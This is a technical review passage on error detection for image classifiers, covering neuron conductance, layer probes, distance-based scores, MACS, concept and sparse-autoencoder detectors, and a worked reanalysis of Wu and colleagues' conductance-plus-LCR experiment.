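Let the input be (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0). Along the path, both coordinates equal α. The unit y₁ rises steadily from 0 to 1, and each unit of rise adds 2 to the output, so its conductance is 2. The unit y₂ stays at 0 until α reaches 0.5 and then rises to 0.5. Each unit of rise subtracts 1 from the output, so its conductance is −0.5. The two conductances add up to 1.5, which equals the output for (1, 1) minus the baseline's output of 0.

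Simpler measures can go wrong here. The activation of y₂ is positive (0.5), although y₂ lowers the output. Multiplying each input by its gradient at (1, 1) gives 2 and −1, which add up to 1 instead of 1.5, because this treats x₂ as having an effect all the way from 0.

The hidden units' gradients never change in this network, so the path contributes little. If a later layer caps the output at 1, the output reaches the cap at α = 0.5, before y₂ has begun to rise, and the conductances become 1 for y₁ and 0 for y₂. All the gradients are 0 at the finished input, so a method that used only those gradients would attribute nothing to either unit.

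### The ten-step computation

Computed directly from its definition, conductance is expensive. InceptionV3, the network that Wu and colleagues used for ImageNet pictures, takes a colour image of 299 × 299 pixels, which makes 268,203 input values to sum over. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, found an exact shortcut. As the image brightens, the separate effects of all the pixels on a unit add up to the change in that unit, which a program can simply read off. The sum over pixels disappears:

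Cond(y) = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) (dy/dα) dα ≈ Σₖ (∂F/∂y at step k) × (y at step k − y at step k − 1)

With ten steps in the small network, y₁ rises by 0.1 at each step, giving 10 × 2 × 0.1 = 2. The other unit rises only in the last five steps, giving 5 × (−1) × 0.1 = −0.5.

Wu and colleagues also use ten steps, fewer than Sundararajan and colleagues recommend for pixels. A test by Shrikumar and colleagues suggests that this may do little harm. On a classifier of handwritten digits, they reset a tenth of a layer's units to their black-image values and compared the change in the output with the change that the units' contributions predicted. In the second convolutional layer, the average error was 255.5 with ten steps and 255.7 with a hundred. It was 255.3 when they used only the gradient at the finished image times the unit's change from the baseline, so the path made almost no difference in that network.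 Shrikumar and colleagues warn against generalizing from this, because gradients at the finished image fail when the output has levelled off.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) call conductance arguably the most principled way to apply integrated gradients inside a network, but note that recent benchmarks use shortcuts instead. One shortcut ignores the image's path and moves the hidden units' values in a straight line from baseline to final.

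Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2019), in the conference version of *How Important Is a Neuron?*, show what can go wrong with that. Let y₁ = x₁² and y₂ = x₂, with an output of √y₁ × y₂, which is just x₁x₂. Going from (0, 0) to (1, 1), each input earns half the credit, and so does each unit under conductance. The straight line through the hidden values gives y₁ a third and y₂ two thirds, although each unit depends on a single input. (The paper prints two thirds for y₁, having dropped a factor of one half, but the mismatch is real.)

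### Do high-conductance units matter?

Dhamdhere and colleagues checked this by removing filters from an ImageNet classifier with 5,484 of them. For each of 100 images, they removed filters in descending order of conductance until the predicted label changed. This took 3.7 filters on average and never more than 16.

Dhamdhere and colleagues also measured how well each score matched the drop in the logit when they removed a single filter. The correlation was 0.79 for conductance and only 0.07 for plain activation. It was 0.92 for gradient times activation, which they attribute to the test itself, because removing one filter at a time closely resembles taking a gradient. In another experiment, they trained a simple classifier on only the few filters that scored highest for a class. With five filters, it was right 68.9% of the time when they chose the filters by conductance, 56.9% by gradient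 times activation and 46.5% by activation. With twenty filters, conductance's lead over gradient times activation shrank to about three points.

So conductance identifies units that a prediction depends on, but this doesn't show whether the pattern of important units differs between right and wrong predictions.

### The orange and the matchstick

Wu and colleagues started from the finding that images of one class tend to produce high conductance on the same few feature maps. They found that when the network misclassified an image as that class, those maps often did not have high conductance.

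The main example is a photograph of an orange that InceptionV3 labelled "matchstick" with a probability of 0.991. A photograph of a real matchstick got the same label with a probability of 0.999. The real matchstick had high conductance on a few maps that are typical of its class. The orange lacked these peaks, and its logit came from small contributions spread over many maps.

The table gives averages for four classes. For each class, Wu and colleagues picked the three maps with the highest conductance on correctly classified images. Each cell lists the average for correct predictions first, then the average for wrong ones.

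| Predicted class | Strongest map | Second map | Third map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matchstick | 1.62 / 0.247 | 0.832 / 0.182 | 0.723 / 0.685 |
| Orange | 0.941 / 0.367 | 0.910 / 0.460 | 0.838 / 0.400 |
| Stingray | 1.03 / 0.704 | 0.553 / 0.508 | 0.501 / 0.481 |
| Bison | 1.89 / 0.653 | 0.623 / 0.186 | 0.546 / 0.637 |

The strongest matchstick map, number 720, shows the largest contrast. Its conductance is more than six times as high on real matchsticks as on other things labelled "matchstick". Conductance barely differs between correct and wrong predictions for the third matchstick map and two of the stingray maps, and it is higher for the third bison map when the prediction is wrong. A detector that only checked whether a class's strongest maps had high conductance would therefore work well for some classes and poorly for others. This is a reason to train a detector on the whole pattern, as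 Wu and colleagues went on to do.

Part of the contrast follows from arithmetic. The conductances in a layer add up to the logit's change from the baseline, and the baseline logit for "matchstick" is the same for every image. The orange had a logit of 11.7 and the real matchstick 15.8, so the orange's conductances had to total 4.1 less. The maps were chosen for their high values on correct predictions, which also makes them likely to show the shortfall. A modest difference in logits can't by itself explain the steep drop on map 720 across all the matchstick predictions, but the averages don't show how much the correct and wrong predictions overlap.

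The example is also weaker evidence against confidence scores than the orange's high probability of 0.991 suggests. That is still lower than the other image's 0.999, so MSP already ranks the orange as the more suspect of the two. The raw logit ranks them the same way, so this pair doesn't show that conductance adds anything to confidence.

### What happens at the last layer

The averages in the table come from mixed8, a layer of InceptionV3 with 1,280 feature maps. For their trained detector, Wu and colleagues used only the last convolutional layer, mixed10, because adding other layers brought no improvement. Conductance is much simpler at mixed10.

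The source code of the standard network, in Debian's *inception_v3.py*, shows what comes after mixed10. The layer has 2,048 feature maps, each a grid of 8 × 8 values. The network averages the 64 values in each grid, which gives 2,048 penultimate features. A single linear layer then turns these into logits. If aₘ is the average of map m, and wₘ is the weight that the predicted class gives to it,

logit = b + Σ wₘaₘ

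where b is a constant for the class. Each of the 64 values in map m affects the logit by the same factor, wₘ/64, whatever the image. The gradient is therefore constant along the path, and only the changes in the map's average remain to be added up. The change from step 0 to step 1, plus the change from step 1 to step 2, and so on, equals the change from start to finish. Everything in between cancels, which leaves

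Cond(m) = wₘ × [aₘ(image) − aₘ(black image)]

Suppose a map has a weight of 0.2 and its average rises from 0.1 for the black image to 0.9 and then 2.0, before falling to 1.6 for the real image. The three steps contribute 0.16, 0.22 and −0.08, which add up to 0.30. The direct calculation, 0.2 × (1.6 − 0.1), also gives 0.30.

One step gives the same answer as ten or a thousand, so no path integral is needed. Dhamdhere and colleagues list this as a property of the method and treat it as a sanity check, since the right answer is obvious in a linear network. Arora and colleagues also note that the integral reduces to a simple product when the gradient is constant. Wu and colleagues count eleven runs of the network per image, plus the backward passes that compute gradients. The simplified formula needs only the run that produced the prediction, because the owner can compute the black image's values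 once and store them.

The simplification doesn't apply to mixed8, because two more blocks of convolutions and ReLUs lie between it and the output. It also assumes that Wu and colleagues kept the standard ending when they adapted the network to 50 and 100 classes, but they don't say whether they did. A widely copied recipe, which hsleonis (2021) posted as *Inception v3 Neural Network*, inserts 1,024 ReLU units between the averaging and the final layer. With that ending, the gradient can change along the path as units switch on or off, so the formula is no longer exact.

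ResNet20, which Wu and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, also ends in averaging and a linear layer. But the output of its last convolution goes through an addition and a ReLU before the averaging, so the formula holds only for values taken after that ReLU.

### Is the signal an interpretation?

With the standard ending, the conductance vector is computed from the penultimate features by subtracting the black image's features, which are the same for every picture, and multiplying each difference by the predicted class's weight for that feature. Neither step adds information about the image beyond the features and the predicted label.

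If no weight is exactly zero, anyone who knows the predicted class can undo both steps, recover the features and compute all the logits from them. MSP and the margin can therefore be computed from the conductance vector, and a detector trained on it may succeed partly by relearning how confident the classifier was. The detector may also find patterns that are missing from the logits, since 2,048 features can hold more information than 50 or 100 logits. But a detector trained directly on the features could find those patterns too.

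The reweighting could still make learning easier when there are few errors to learn from, because it enlarges the features that the predicted class relies on. But it also shrinks evidence for the competing class. A map that responds to oranges may have a weight near zero for "matchstick", so its conductance will be small even when it responds strongly. Multiplying instead by the difference between the two classes' weights would give each map's contribution to the gap between their logits, which decided the prediction.

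*FaCT* (2025) compares the two classes when it explains why a network mistook a basketball for a volleyball. It identifies the concepts that were active in the image and shows what each one responded to and how much it contributed to both logits, so a person can see what went wrong. Wu and colleagues' detector receives 2,048 unnamed numbers and returns a score, and it can work without anyone knowing what any of the maps represent.

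Dhamdhere and colleagues wrote in their 2019 version that "all our claims are about importance, and not about interpretability". They suggested that people could label the filters by hand, so a program could report that, say, a fifth of a prediction came from glare. Wu and colleagues go further by describing a check of the maps as a check of whether the network relied on matchstick features. Dhamdhere and colleagues' examples show why that claim needs separate evidence. A filter that was important for meerkats also had high conductance for a titi monkey, apparently because of the eyes, and one that was important for cheeseburgers had high conductance for a bagel. Map 720 might likewise respond to thin sticks or to a flame.

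Such a label is hard to test. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, examined the usual measures of how well a description fits a unit. Many failed simple checks, giving the same score even after massive changes to the data recording which images contain the concept.

Better support for treating single units as meaningful parts of a computation comes from language models. Arora and colleagues used a different attribution method to find about 200 neurons in one such model, then kept them active and fixed the other neurons at their average values. The model still chose between singular and plural verbs almost as before, which confirmed the importance of the 200. A similar intervention on map 720 would show whether matchstick predictions depend on it, but not what it detects.

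Summing each map over its grid also discards the location of the evidence. *When Can We Trust Deep Neural Networks?* (2026) keeps the location, using heatmaps of the regions behind a "no defect" answer to find missed defects in industrial images. An inspector can check such a heatmap against the image, which is impossible with a list of 2,048 contributions.

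## Other signals from inside the network: layer probes, activation patterns and distances

Conductance at the last layer may largely duplicate the classifier's confidence. Other white-box detectors also use earlier layers, or compare an image's features with those of the training images. They are therefore more likely to pick up information that MSP lacks, but in most tests on ordinary errors they do no better than MSP.

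### A small classifier on every layer

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the values at one layer of a finished network, leaving the network itself unchanged. If xᵢ is the vector of values at layer i, the probe computes

ŷᵢ = softmax(Wᵢxᵢ + bᵢ)

and training sets Wᵢ and bᵢ so that ŷᵢ predicts the image's true class. The probe's answer is a guess at the class from that layer alone. If the probes mostly favour "dog" and the network's final answer is "cat", the prediction looks suspect.

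Chen, Navrátil and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Scoring Using Whitebox Meta-models with Linear Classifier Probes*, used probes to detect errors. They put probes on 17 layers of a CIFAR-10 classifier, which gave 170 class scores per image. They then trained a second model on these scores, using examples of right and wrong predictions, to estimate whether a prediction is correct. For the second model, they tried logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the scores, and gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. For comparison, they trained the same two types of model on only the classifier's ten final probabilities.

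A classifier makes unusually few errors on its own training images, so Chen and colleagues used separate sets of images: 30,000 for the classifier, 10,000 for the probes and the second model, 10,000 for tuning and 10,000 for the test. They ran the experiment once with correct labels and once after replacing 30% of the training labels with random wrong ones. The classifier got 90.4% of the test images right in the first case and 77.4% in the second. The table gives the AUROC of each detector.

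| Detector | Correct labels | 30% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Outputs only, logistic regression | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Outputs only, gradient boosting | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| All probes, logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| All probes, gradient boosting | 0.91 | 0.88 |

With correct labels, 170 numbers from inside the network did no better than maximum softmax probability (MSP), a single number, and did worse when used with logistic regression. With wrong labels, performance fell sharply for MSP but barely for the probes. Learning from the outputs raised the score from 0.74 to 0.80, and adding the inner layers raised it to 0.88.

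Chen and colleagues also checked which scores the gradient boosting model relied on. With correct labels, the most important ones included the last layer's scores for the top two classes, which together roughly correspond to the margin. With wrong labels, the model made very little use of the last layer and mainly used layers 12 to 16. They attribute this to wrong labels affecting the last layer most directly, which leaves the earlier layers more reliable.

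Part of the gain may also come from what the probes learned about the classes from new images. Chen and colleagues trained them on 10,000 images that the classifier had never seen. A probe on the second-to-last layer in effect replaces the classifier's last layer. The outputs-only detector was trained on the same images, but learned from them only whether the classifier was right. Retraining the classifier's last layer on those images and then using its MSP would have shown how much of the gain requires a detector.

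The gain could still be useful, since many real datasets contain wrong labels. In the wrong-label experiment, Chen and colleagues set each detector's threshold to keep 70% of the correct predictions. Of the predictions that passed, 95% were correct with the probes and 87% with MSP. When they added CIFAR-100 photographs, which belong to none of the ten classes, the figures fell to 71% and 54%.

A simpler design uses one layer. Joung, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Probing Network Decisions*, trained a small network on features from the classifier's penultimate layer to predict whether the classifier was right. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.842 on CIFAR-10, but they didn't report MSP's AUROC for the same classifier. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, the detector was right 92.3% of the time, slightly below the 92.9% it would have scored by calling every prediction correct.

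Joung and colleagues suspected that their detector had learned to recognise the classifier's uncertainty. On all four datasets, the predictions it approved had significantly higher MSP and lower entropy than the ones it flagged. That fits their suspicion but doesn't prove it. Errors tend to have low confidence, so any working detector would show the same difference.

### Distance from the training images

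Probe-based detectors have to be trained on examples of errors, but distance-based detectors can work without them because they only measure how close an image is to the training images of each class.

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, proposed the Trust Score. For an image x with predicted class ŷ, it is

T(x) = (distance from x to the nearest other class) / (distance from x to class ŷ)

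where the distance to a class is the distance to its closest training image. Before measuring, the full method drops a chosen fraction of each class's training images, those in the sparsest regions, since they may be outliers. Suppose the closest cat is 2.0 away, the closest dog 3.0 and the closest fox 5.0. If the classifier says "cat", the Trust Score is 3.0/2.0 = 1.5. If it says "dog", the score is 2.0/3.0 = 0.67. A score below 1 means that the nearest training image belongs to a different class from the predicted one.

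The distances can use the values at any layer or the raw data. With raw data, the detector needs the predicted label and a labelled training set but no access to the network, so the same formula can give a black-box or white-box detector.

Jiang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions and with enough data, a low enough Trust Score means the classifier disagrees with the best possible classifier. The prediction may still be right, because the best possible classifier often errs on ambiguous images.

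The Trust Score beat the classifier's own confidence on small datasets with few measurements per example. On images it brought little or no improvement, whichever layer it was computed on, and Jiang and colleagues call the CIFAR-100 result "essentially a negative result". In a separate test on a small digit dataset, the Trust Score's advantage over confidence shrank as the network became more accurate, so it may help less with a strong classifier.

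The Mahalanobis distance compares an image with the average of each class. Write φ for the image's penultimate features, μ_c for the average features of class c, and Σ for the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary around their class averages and how they vary together. The detector computes

M(x) = min over c of (φ − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − μ_c)

and treats a large value as suspect. Σ⁻¹ makes a deviation count for more in directions where the features seldom vary. For example, take two uncorrelated features with variances of 4 and 0.25, and an image that is 2 away from the class average on both. The first feature contributes 2²/4 = 1 and the second 2²/0.25 = 16, for a total of 17.

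The minimum runs over all classes, so it doesn't depend on the predicted label. If the network gives a dog picture the features of a typical cat and labels it "cat", the distance is small and the error goes undetected. The formula measures how familiar an image looks, so it is better suited to detecting unknown classes than ordinary errors.

Shin and Kim tested both distances on 77 altered versions of ImageNet, including corrupted photographs, artistic renditions and naturally difficult pictures. The table gives the average AUROC for telling wrong predictions from correct ones, with each detector used alone on three networks.

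| Detector | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Trust Score | 0.826 | 0.836 | 0.807 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |

The Trust Score stays about two to three points behind MSP. The Mahalanobis distance depends much more on the network, and on ViT-B/16 it is worse than guessing. One weakness that Shin and Kim identify is the single Σ for all classes, which ignores differences in how each class's features vary. (A detector that loses to MSP alone may still help when fused with it, which is a separate question.)

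Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, found the same weakness on CIFAR-100. At detecting ordinary errors, a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.46 on VGG16, a convolutional network, and 0.72 on ViT-B/16. But at telling CIFAR-100 images from photographs of places, it scored 0.97 on ViT-B/16, compared with 0.84 for MSP.

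A version that combines distances from several layers has to learn from examples how to weight them, and the wrong examples can make it fail. On ViT-B/16, it scored 0.99 on the photographs of places after learning from other photographs of places. After learning from house numbers instead, it scored 0.03, meaning it ranked nearly every pair in the wrong order.

### MACS: comparing the evidence layer by layer

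Capelli and colleagues' own detector, MACS, needs no examples of errors, attacks or unknown classes. Like the probes, it estimates the image's class at each layer, but it then compares the whole sequence of estimates with what is typical for the predicted class.

At each chosen layer, MACS compresses the layer's input, keeping the directions in which the layer's weights have the most effect. It then assigns the compressed vector to clusters found among the training images. An image can belong partly to several clusters. Finally, MACS looks up the classes of the training images in those clusters.

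Suppose an image belongs 80% to a cluster of 60% cats, 30% dogs and 10% foxes, and 20% to a cluster of 10% cats, 80% dogs and 10% foxes. The layer's estimate for cat is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5. The same calculation gives 0.4 for dog and 0.1 for fox.

The estimates from all the layers form a table with a row for each class and a column for each layer. MACS builds a reference table for each class from training images that the network classified correctly with high confidence. An image's score is the cosine similarity between its table and the reference table for its predicted class. The score is 1 when the two tables are proportional and 0 when they don't overlap.

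For example, with scores in the order cat, dog, fox, the reference for "cat" might be (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) at an early layer and (0.9, 0.1, 0) at a late one. An image with (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.2, 0) at those layers gets a similarity of 0.99. An image with (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.6, 0) gets 0.71, so a "cat" label on it would look more suspect.

Capelli and colleagues used 13 layers of VGG16 and 25 of ViT-B/16. The two networks classified 77.0% and 86.6% of the CIFAR-100 test images correctly, respectively. The table compares MACS with MSP and feature squeezing. Feature squeezing is a black-box method that runs the network on simplified copies of the image, such as copies with fewer colour levels or some smoothing, and checks how much the output changes. The first row gives the AUROC for detecting ordinary errors, and the other rows give the AUROC for detecting attacked images.

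| Task | VGG16: MACS | VGG16: MSP | VGG16: squeezing | ViT-B/16: MACS | ViT-B/16: MSP | ViT-B/16: squeezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| C&W attack | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| DeepFool attack | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| BIM attack | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| PGD attack | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.81 |

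On ordinary errors, MACS is 0.03 to 0.04 behind MSP. When the threshold is set to accept 95% of correct predictions, MACS does slightly better than MSP, but both miss more than half of the errors. MACS misses 63% of VGG16's errors and 55% of ViT-B/16's, while MSP misses 65% and 57%.

The C&W and DeepFool attacks, as configured here, put the wrong class only slightly ahead of the right one, so confidence is low on the attacked images and MSP catches them. BIM and PGD take repeated steps along the gradient and produce wrong answers with high confidence. MSP does little better than chance at detecting these, but MACS still works because the earlier layers don't show the usual pattern for the wrong class.

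Casper and colleagues argue that an AI system has too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors who can only submit inputs and study outputs will miss unusual failures, such as those that attacks cause. Auditors with white-box access can search for such failures more effectively, study parts of the system separately and trace a problem to its cause. The PGD results support the claim about attacks, since internal values reveal wrong predictions that confidence does not flag. The results for ordinary errors give no such support, since neither MACS nor the probes trained on correct labels had a higher AUROC than MSP.

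Even for detecting attacks, internal access may not be necessary. Feature squeezing needs only repeated queries, and it beats MACS against PGD on VGG16 by 0.91 to 0.79, though it loses on ViT-B/16. With thresholds that accept 95% of correct predictions, feature squeezing misses fewer PGD images on both networks. It misses 32% on VGG16, compared with 73% for MACS, and 48% on ViT-B/16, compared with 53%. MACS is much faster, however. On VGG16 it adds 2.8 times the network's own running time, while feature squeezing adds roughly 290 times. On ViT-B/16 MACS adds about as much time as the network itself takes, while feature squeezing adds roughly 180 times as much.

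All four attacks target only the classifier, not the detector. An attacker who knew about MACS could also try to make the earlier layers look typical of the wrong class, and these results don't show how well MACS would detect such an attack.

### Concepts that people can understand

MACS can show at which layer an image departs from the usual pattern, but not what the network detected there. Several detectors from 2025 and 2026 are designed to describe the evidence in terms people can understand.

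*Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* uses CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. The method takes a list of visual features for each class, such as "humps on back" and "shaggy coat" for a camel, and scores the image against every feature of every class. Confidence is high when nearly all the highest-scoring features belong to one class, and low when they come from several. In one example, CLIP mistakes a ship for a car, and the high-scoring features, including "four wheels" and "cargo area", are split between car and truck.

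The method is easy to interpret, yet it needs only CLIP's match scores, not its inner layers. With a ViT-B/32 version of CLIP, its AUROC was 0.890 on CIFAR-10, against 0.889 for MSP. On CIFAR-100 it was 0.834 against 0.812, and on ImageNet 0.809 against 0.794. These comparisons aren't quite fair, because scoring by concepts also changes the predictions. On ImageNet it raised accuracy from 58.4% to 63.2%, so the two detectors were tested on different errors. A fairer comparison uses MSP computed from the same concepts, with their scores averaged for each class. This MSP reached 0.825 on CIFAR-100 and 0.808 on ImageNet, so the method's gains shrink to 0.009 and 0.001.

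Sparse autoencoders get their concepts from the classifier itself. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to convert a layer's values into a much longer list in which only a few entries are active, and to reconstruct the original values from that list. Researchers hope that each entry stands for something a person can recognise, such as a guitar or a butterfly.

*FailSAE* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) trains a sparse autoencoder with 49,152 entries on the second-to-last layer of CLIP's image network. The detector keeps the 300 strongest entries for each image and passes them to a five-layer network, which classifies the prediction as correct or incorrect. It reached an AUROC of 0.939 on CIFAR-10, 0.856 on CIFAR-100 and 0.814 on ImageNet, and beat four other detectors on all three datasets.

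MSP wasn't among the four, so these results don't show whether the detector beats it. The test set also mixed clean, corrupted and attacked images, so part of the score may come from recognising attacks or noise.

The sparse description accounts for less than half of the gain. On CIFAR-10, a detector that used the layer's original values scored 0.776, and one that used an ordinary sparse autoencoder scored 0.821. Training the autoencoder itself further, on examples of errors, raised the score to 0.939. Ma and colleagues then inspected the 2,458 entries with the strongest average activation and found that only 25.5% of them responded to images with a consistent, class-related concept.

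However, among the 1,000 most frequently active entries, 703 were specific to particular classes when the network's predictions were correct, compared with 586 when it made ordinary errors. This resembles the pattern in Wu and colleagues' example of the orange and the matchstick.

Most other recent work with sparse autoencoders aims to detect unfamiliar images rather than classifier errors. Oh, Shin and Kim (2026), in *Sparsity as a Key*, found that familiar images of one class tend to activate the same entries, and used departures from that pattern to detect unfamiliar images. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) and *When Confidence Lacks Concepts* (2026) also look for unfamiliar images. *Concept-SAE* (2025) comes closer to error detection. It reports that the network's concepts were less clear-cut for wrong predictions than for correct ones at every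 layer tested, but it tests the resulting detector on attacked images.

Shin and Kim tried a sparse autoencoder in their distance-based error detector, where it did about two points worse than a standard method of compressing the features. The autoencoder picks different entries for different images, so images of the same class no longer lie close together. None of these results shows a sparse autoencoder beating MSP on ordinary errors.

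### A warning from spectral analysis

*FailSAE* leaves out the MSP baseline. A baseline that doesn't work can be more misleading, because it makes almost any detector look good.

*Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (Arunan J, 2026) treats the activations at five points in a network as signals, like sound recordings. The detector measures their frequencies, their patterns at different scales and simple statistics such as the variance, and a small network learns to predict errors from these measurements. The paper reports an average AUROC of 0.790 on CIFAR-10, against 0.505 for MSP.

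The average comes from three training runs that differed only in their random starting point. They scored 0.500, 0.909 and 0.962, so one run learned nothing useful. With so few runs and such varied scores, a standard 95% confidence interval for the average extends from 0.16 to above the maximum score of 1. The paper acknowledges the instability but still presents the average as a substantial improvement over MSP.

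The figure for MSP is harder to explain. The classifier was 94% accurate, and other studies found that MSP had an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.94 on CIFAR-10 classifiers of similar accuracy. Arunan J suggests that the task is hard because correct and wrong predictions come from the same kind of image, but that was equally true in those studies. Six other standard detectors also did badly, with five scoring between 0.502 and 0.557 and the Mahalanobis distance scoring 0.327. When seven established methods fail together, an error in the evaluation is more likely than a weakness they all share. If MSP had scored 0.91, only the best of the three runs would have beaten it.

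Even the results from the good runs may be inflated. Arunan J took the detector's training examples from the validation set and also reported results on that set, without describing any separation between the training and test images. If the detector was trained on some of the test images, it could have partly memorised which ones the classifier gets wrong.

The evidence for the spectral idea itself is also weak. The paper's central measure, the change in frequencies from one layer to the next, was only 1.9% higher for wrong predictions than for correct ones. If both groups follow bell curves, a difference of the reported size gives an AUROC of about 0.55. Removing the frequency measurements from the detector raised its score from 0.909 to 0.958, although Arunan J cautions that the two versions were trained for different lengths of time. On a smaller network, ResNet-18, the full detector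 scored 0.519.

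## The 2019 experiment that compared and combined the two

Wu and colleagues compared conductance and LCR on three image classifiers. One was ResNet20, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. The other two were versions of the larger InceptionV3, one for 50 of ImageNet's thousand classes and one for 100. For each classifier, they built one detector from conductance, one from LCR, and one from both scores. The combined detector had the highest AUROC on all three classifiers, but mostly by a small amount. They didn't compare any of the detectors with MSP.

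### How they built the detectors

The researchers divided each dataset into training, validation and test images and kept the same division at every stage. They trained the detectors on the training images, used the validation images to choose thresholds and calculate AUROC, and used the test images to measure recall at those thresholds.

The conductance detector is a small two-layer neural network. It takes the conductance of every feature map in the classifier's last convolutional layer and scores how likely the prediction is to be wrong.

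LCR is already a single number, so it needs no training, but someone has to decide how to make the mutants. Wu and colleagues tried Gaussian fuzzing and neuron activation inversion on the 100-class network, altering 0.15%, 0.2% or 0.25% of its convolution kernels (the small grids of weights that make up its filters). They chose inversion at 0.2%. With that setting, LCR averaged 0.415 for wrong predictions (standard deviation 0.230) and 0.071 for correct ones (standard deviation 0.140). The ranges within one standard deviation of these averages overlap slightly, since 0.415 − 0.230 = 0.185 is below 0.071 + 0.140 = 0.211. The overlap was larger for the other five settings.

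They used the same setting for the 50-class network and a rate of 0.1% for ResNet20. They used 100 mutants of each classifier because the AUROC on the 100-class validation images stopped improving at about that number. They ran every image through all 100 mutants, without the early stopping that Wang and colleagues had used.

The combined detector is another small classifier whose only inputs are the conductance detector's score and the LCR. Wu and colleagues tried four types: a neural network with two hidden layers of ten units, a random forest (which averages many decision trees), and linear and quadratic discriminant analysis, which fit bell curves to the correct and the wrong predictions. The neural network had the highest AUROC on every dataset, so the results below are for that type unless stated otherwise.

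### What they found

The table gives the AUROC on the validation images and the recalls on the test images. The researchers set each threshold so that the two recalls were nearly equal on the validation images.

| Classifier | Detector | Validation AUROC | Test recall, correct predictions | Test recall, wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Conductance | 0.927 | 0.863 | 0.850 |
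| | LCR | 0.887 | 0.841 | 0.806 |
| | Both | 0.933 | 0.870 | 0.861 |
| InceptionV3, 50 classes | Conductance | 0.944 | 0.820 | 0.886 |
| | LCR | 0.931 | 0.816 | 0.943 |
| | Both | 0.957 | 0.842 | 0.960 |
| InceptionV3, 100 classes | Conductance | 0.941 | 0.847 | 0.896 |
| | LCR | 0.901 | 0.812 | 0.856 |
| | Both | 0.946 | 0.858 | 0.890 |

Conductance had a higher AUROC than LCR in every test, and Wu and colleagues conclude that it generally works better. However, LCR did better in the 50-class test despite its lower AUROC. The recalls there are consistent with a test set of 2,500 images with 175 errors, of which conductance caught 155 and LCR caught 165. LCR also raised about nine more false alarms, but each detector raised more than 400, so the increase is small for ten more errors caught.

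The same test provides the best evidence for combining the two methods. The combined detector caught 168 errors and raised about 50 fewer false alarms than conductance and 60 fewer than LCR. Both recalls improved, so the drop in false alarms didn't come from missing more errors. On CIFAR-10, both recalls were also higher than with conductance, but only by about one percentage point.

With 100 classes, the combined detector raised about 50 fewer false alarms than conductance alone, but it caught 495 errors instead of 498. Moving the threshold could have produced some of that difference without any new information. The random forest allows a cleaner comparison because it kept the same share of correct predictions as conductance alone (0.847). It caught 502 of the 556 errors, so adding LCR caught four more errors at the same rate of false alarms.

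The gain also depends on the type of combining classifier. The least successful type improved on conductance's AUROC by 0.001 on CIFAR-10, 0.001 with 100 classes and 0.004 with 50 classes. The neural network's gains were 0.006, 0.005 and 0.013 respectively. The researchers picked the neural network after seeing how all four types did on the validation images, so its AUROCs on those images may be slightly too high. They didn't report AUROC on the test images.

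### The 100-class test in full

The 100-class network misclassified 556 of its 5,000 test images, so without a detector 11.1% of its predictions were wrong. The combined detector caught 495 of these errors and raised 630 false alarms. It discarded 1,125 predictions, more than half of them correct, and accepted 3,875, of which 61 were wrong. Selective risk fell to 1.6%, at a coverage of 77.5%.

Wu and colleagues then assume that specialists label all 1,125 discarded images correctly, and they report a resulting accuracy of 98.4% over the 5,000 images. That figure is actually the accuracy on the accepted images alone, 3,814 out of 3,875. Under their assumption, the only errors left would be the 61 among the accepted images, so the overall accuracy would be 4,939 out of 5,000, or 98.8%.

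They also report two other thresholds. One keeps nearly all the correct predictions but catches only 310 errors, with 120 false alarms. The other catches 99.5% of the errors but keeps only 43.0% of the correct predictions. The table compares all three thresholds. The counts in its last row are calculated from those percentages.

| Threshold | Errors caught | False alarms | Images accepted | Errors among them | Selective risk |
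|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0 | 0 | 5,000 | 556 | 11.1% |
| Few discards | 310 | 120 | 4,570 | 246 | 5.4% |
| Balanced recalls | 495 | 630 | 3,875 | 61 | 1.6% |
| Few errors accepted | 553 | 2,533 | 1,914 | 3 | 0.2% |

Catching the first 310 errors produces about one false alarm for every 2.6 errors. Catching the next 185 produces 510 more false alarms, or nearly three per error, and catching the last 58 produces another 1,903, or about 33 per error. The best threshold depends on what happens to the discarded images. If a person has to check each one, the first threshold gives them 430 images, 72% of which are errors. Correcting these perfectly would bring overall accuracy to 95.1%. With the balanced threshold, they would have to check 1,125 images to reach 98.8%.

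### What the extra signal costs

LCR takes 100 runs of the network per image, one for each mutant. Wu and colleagues use 11 runs plus gradients to compute conductance, but it requires no extra runs if their networks have the standard ending.

Early stopping would make LCR only somewhat cheaper, since it saves least on correct predictions, which are the majority.

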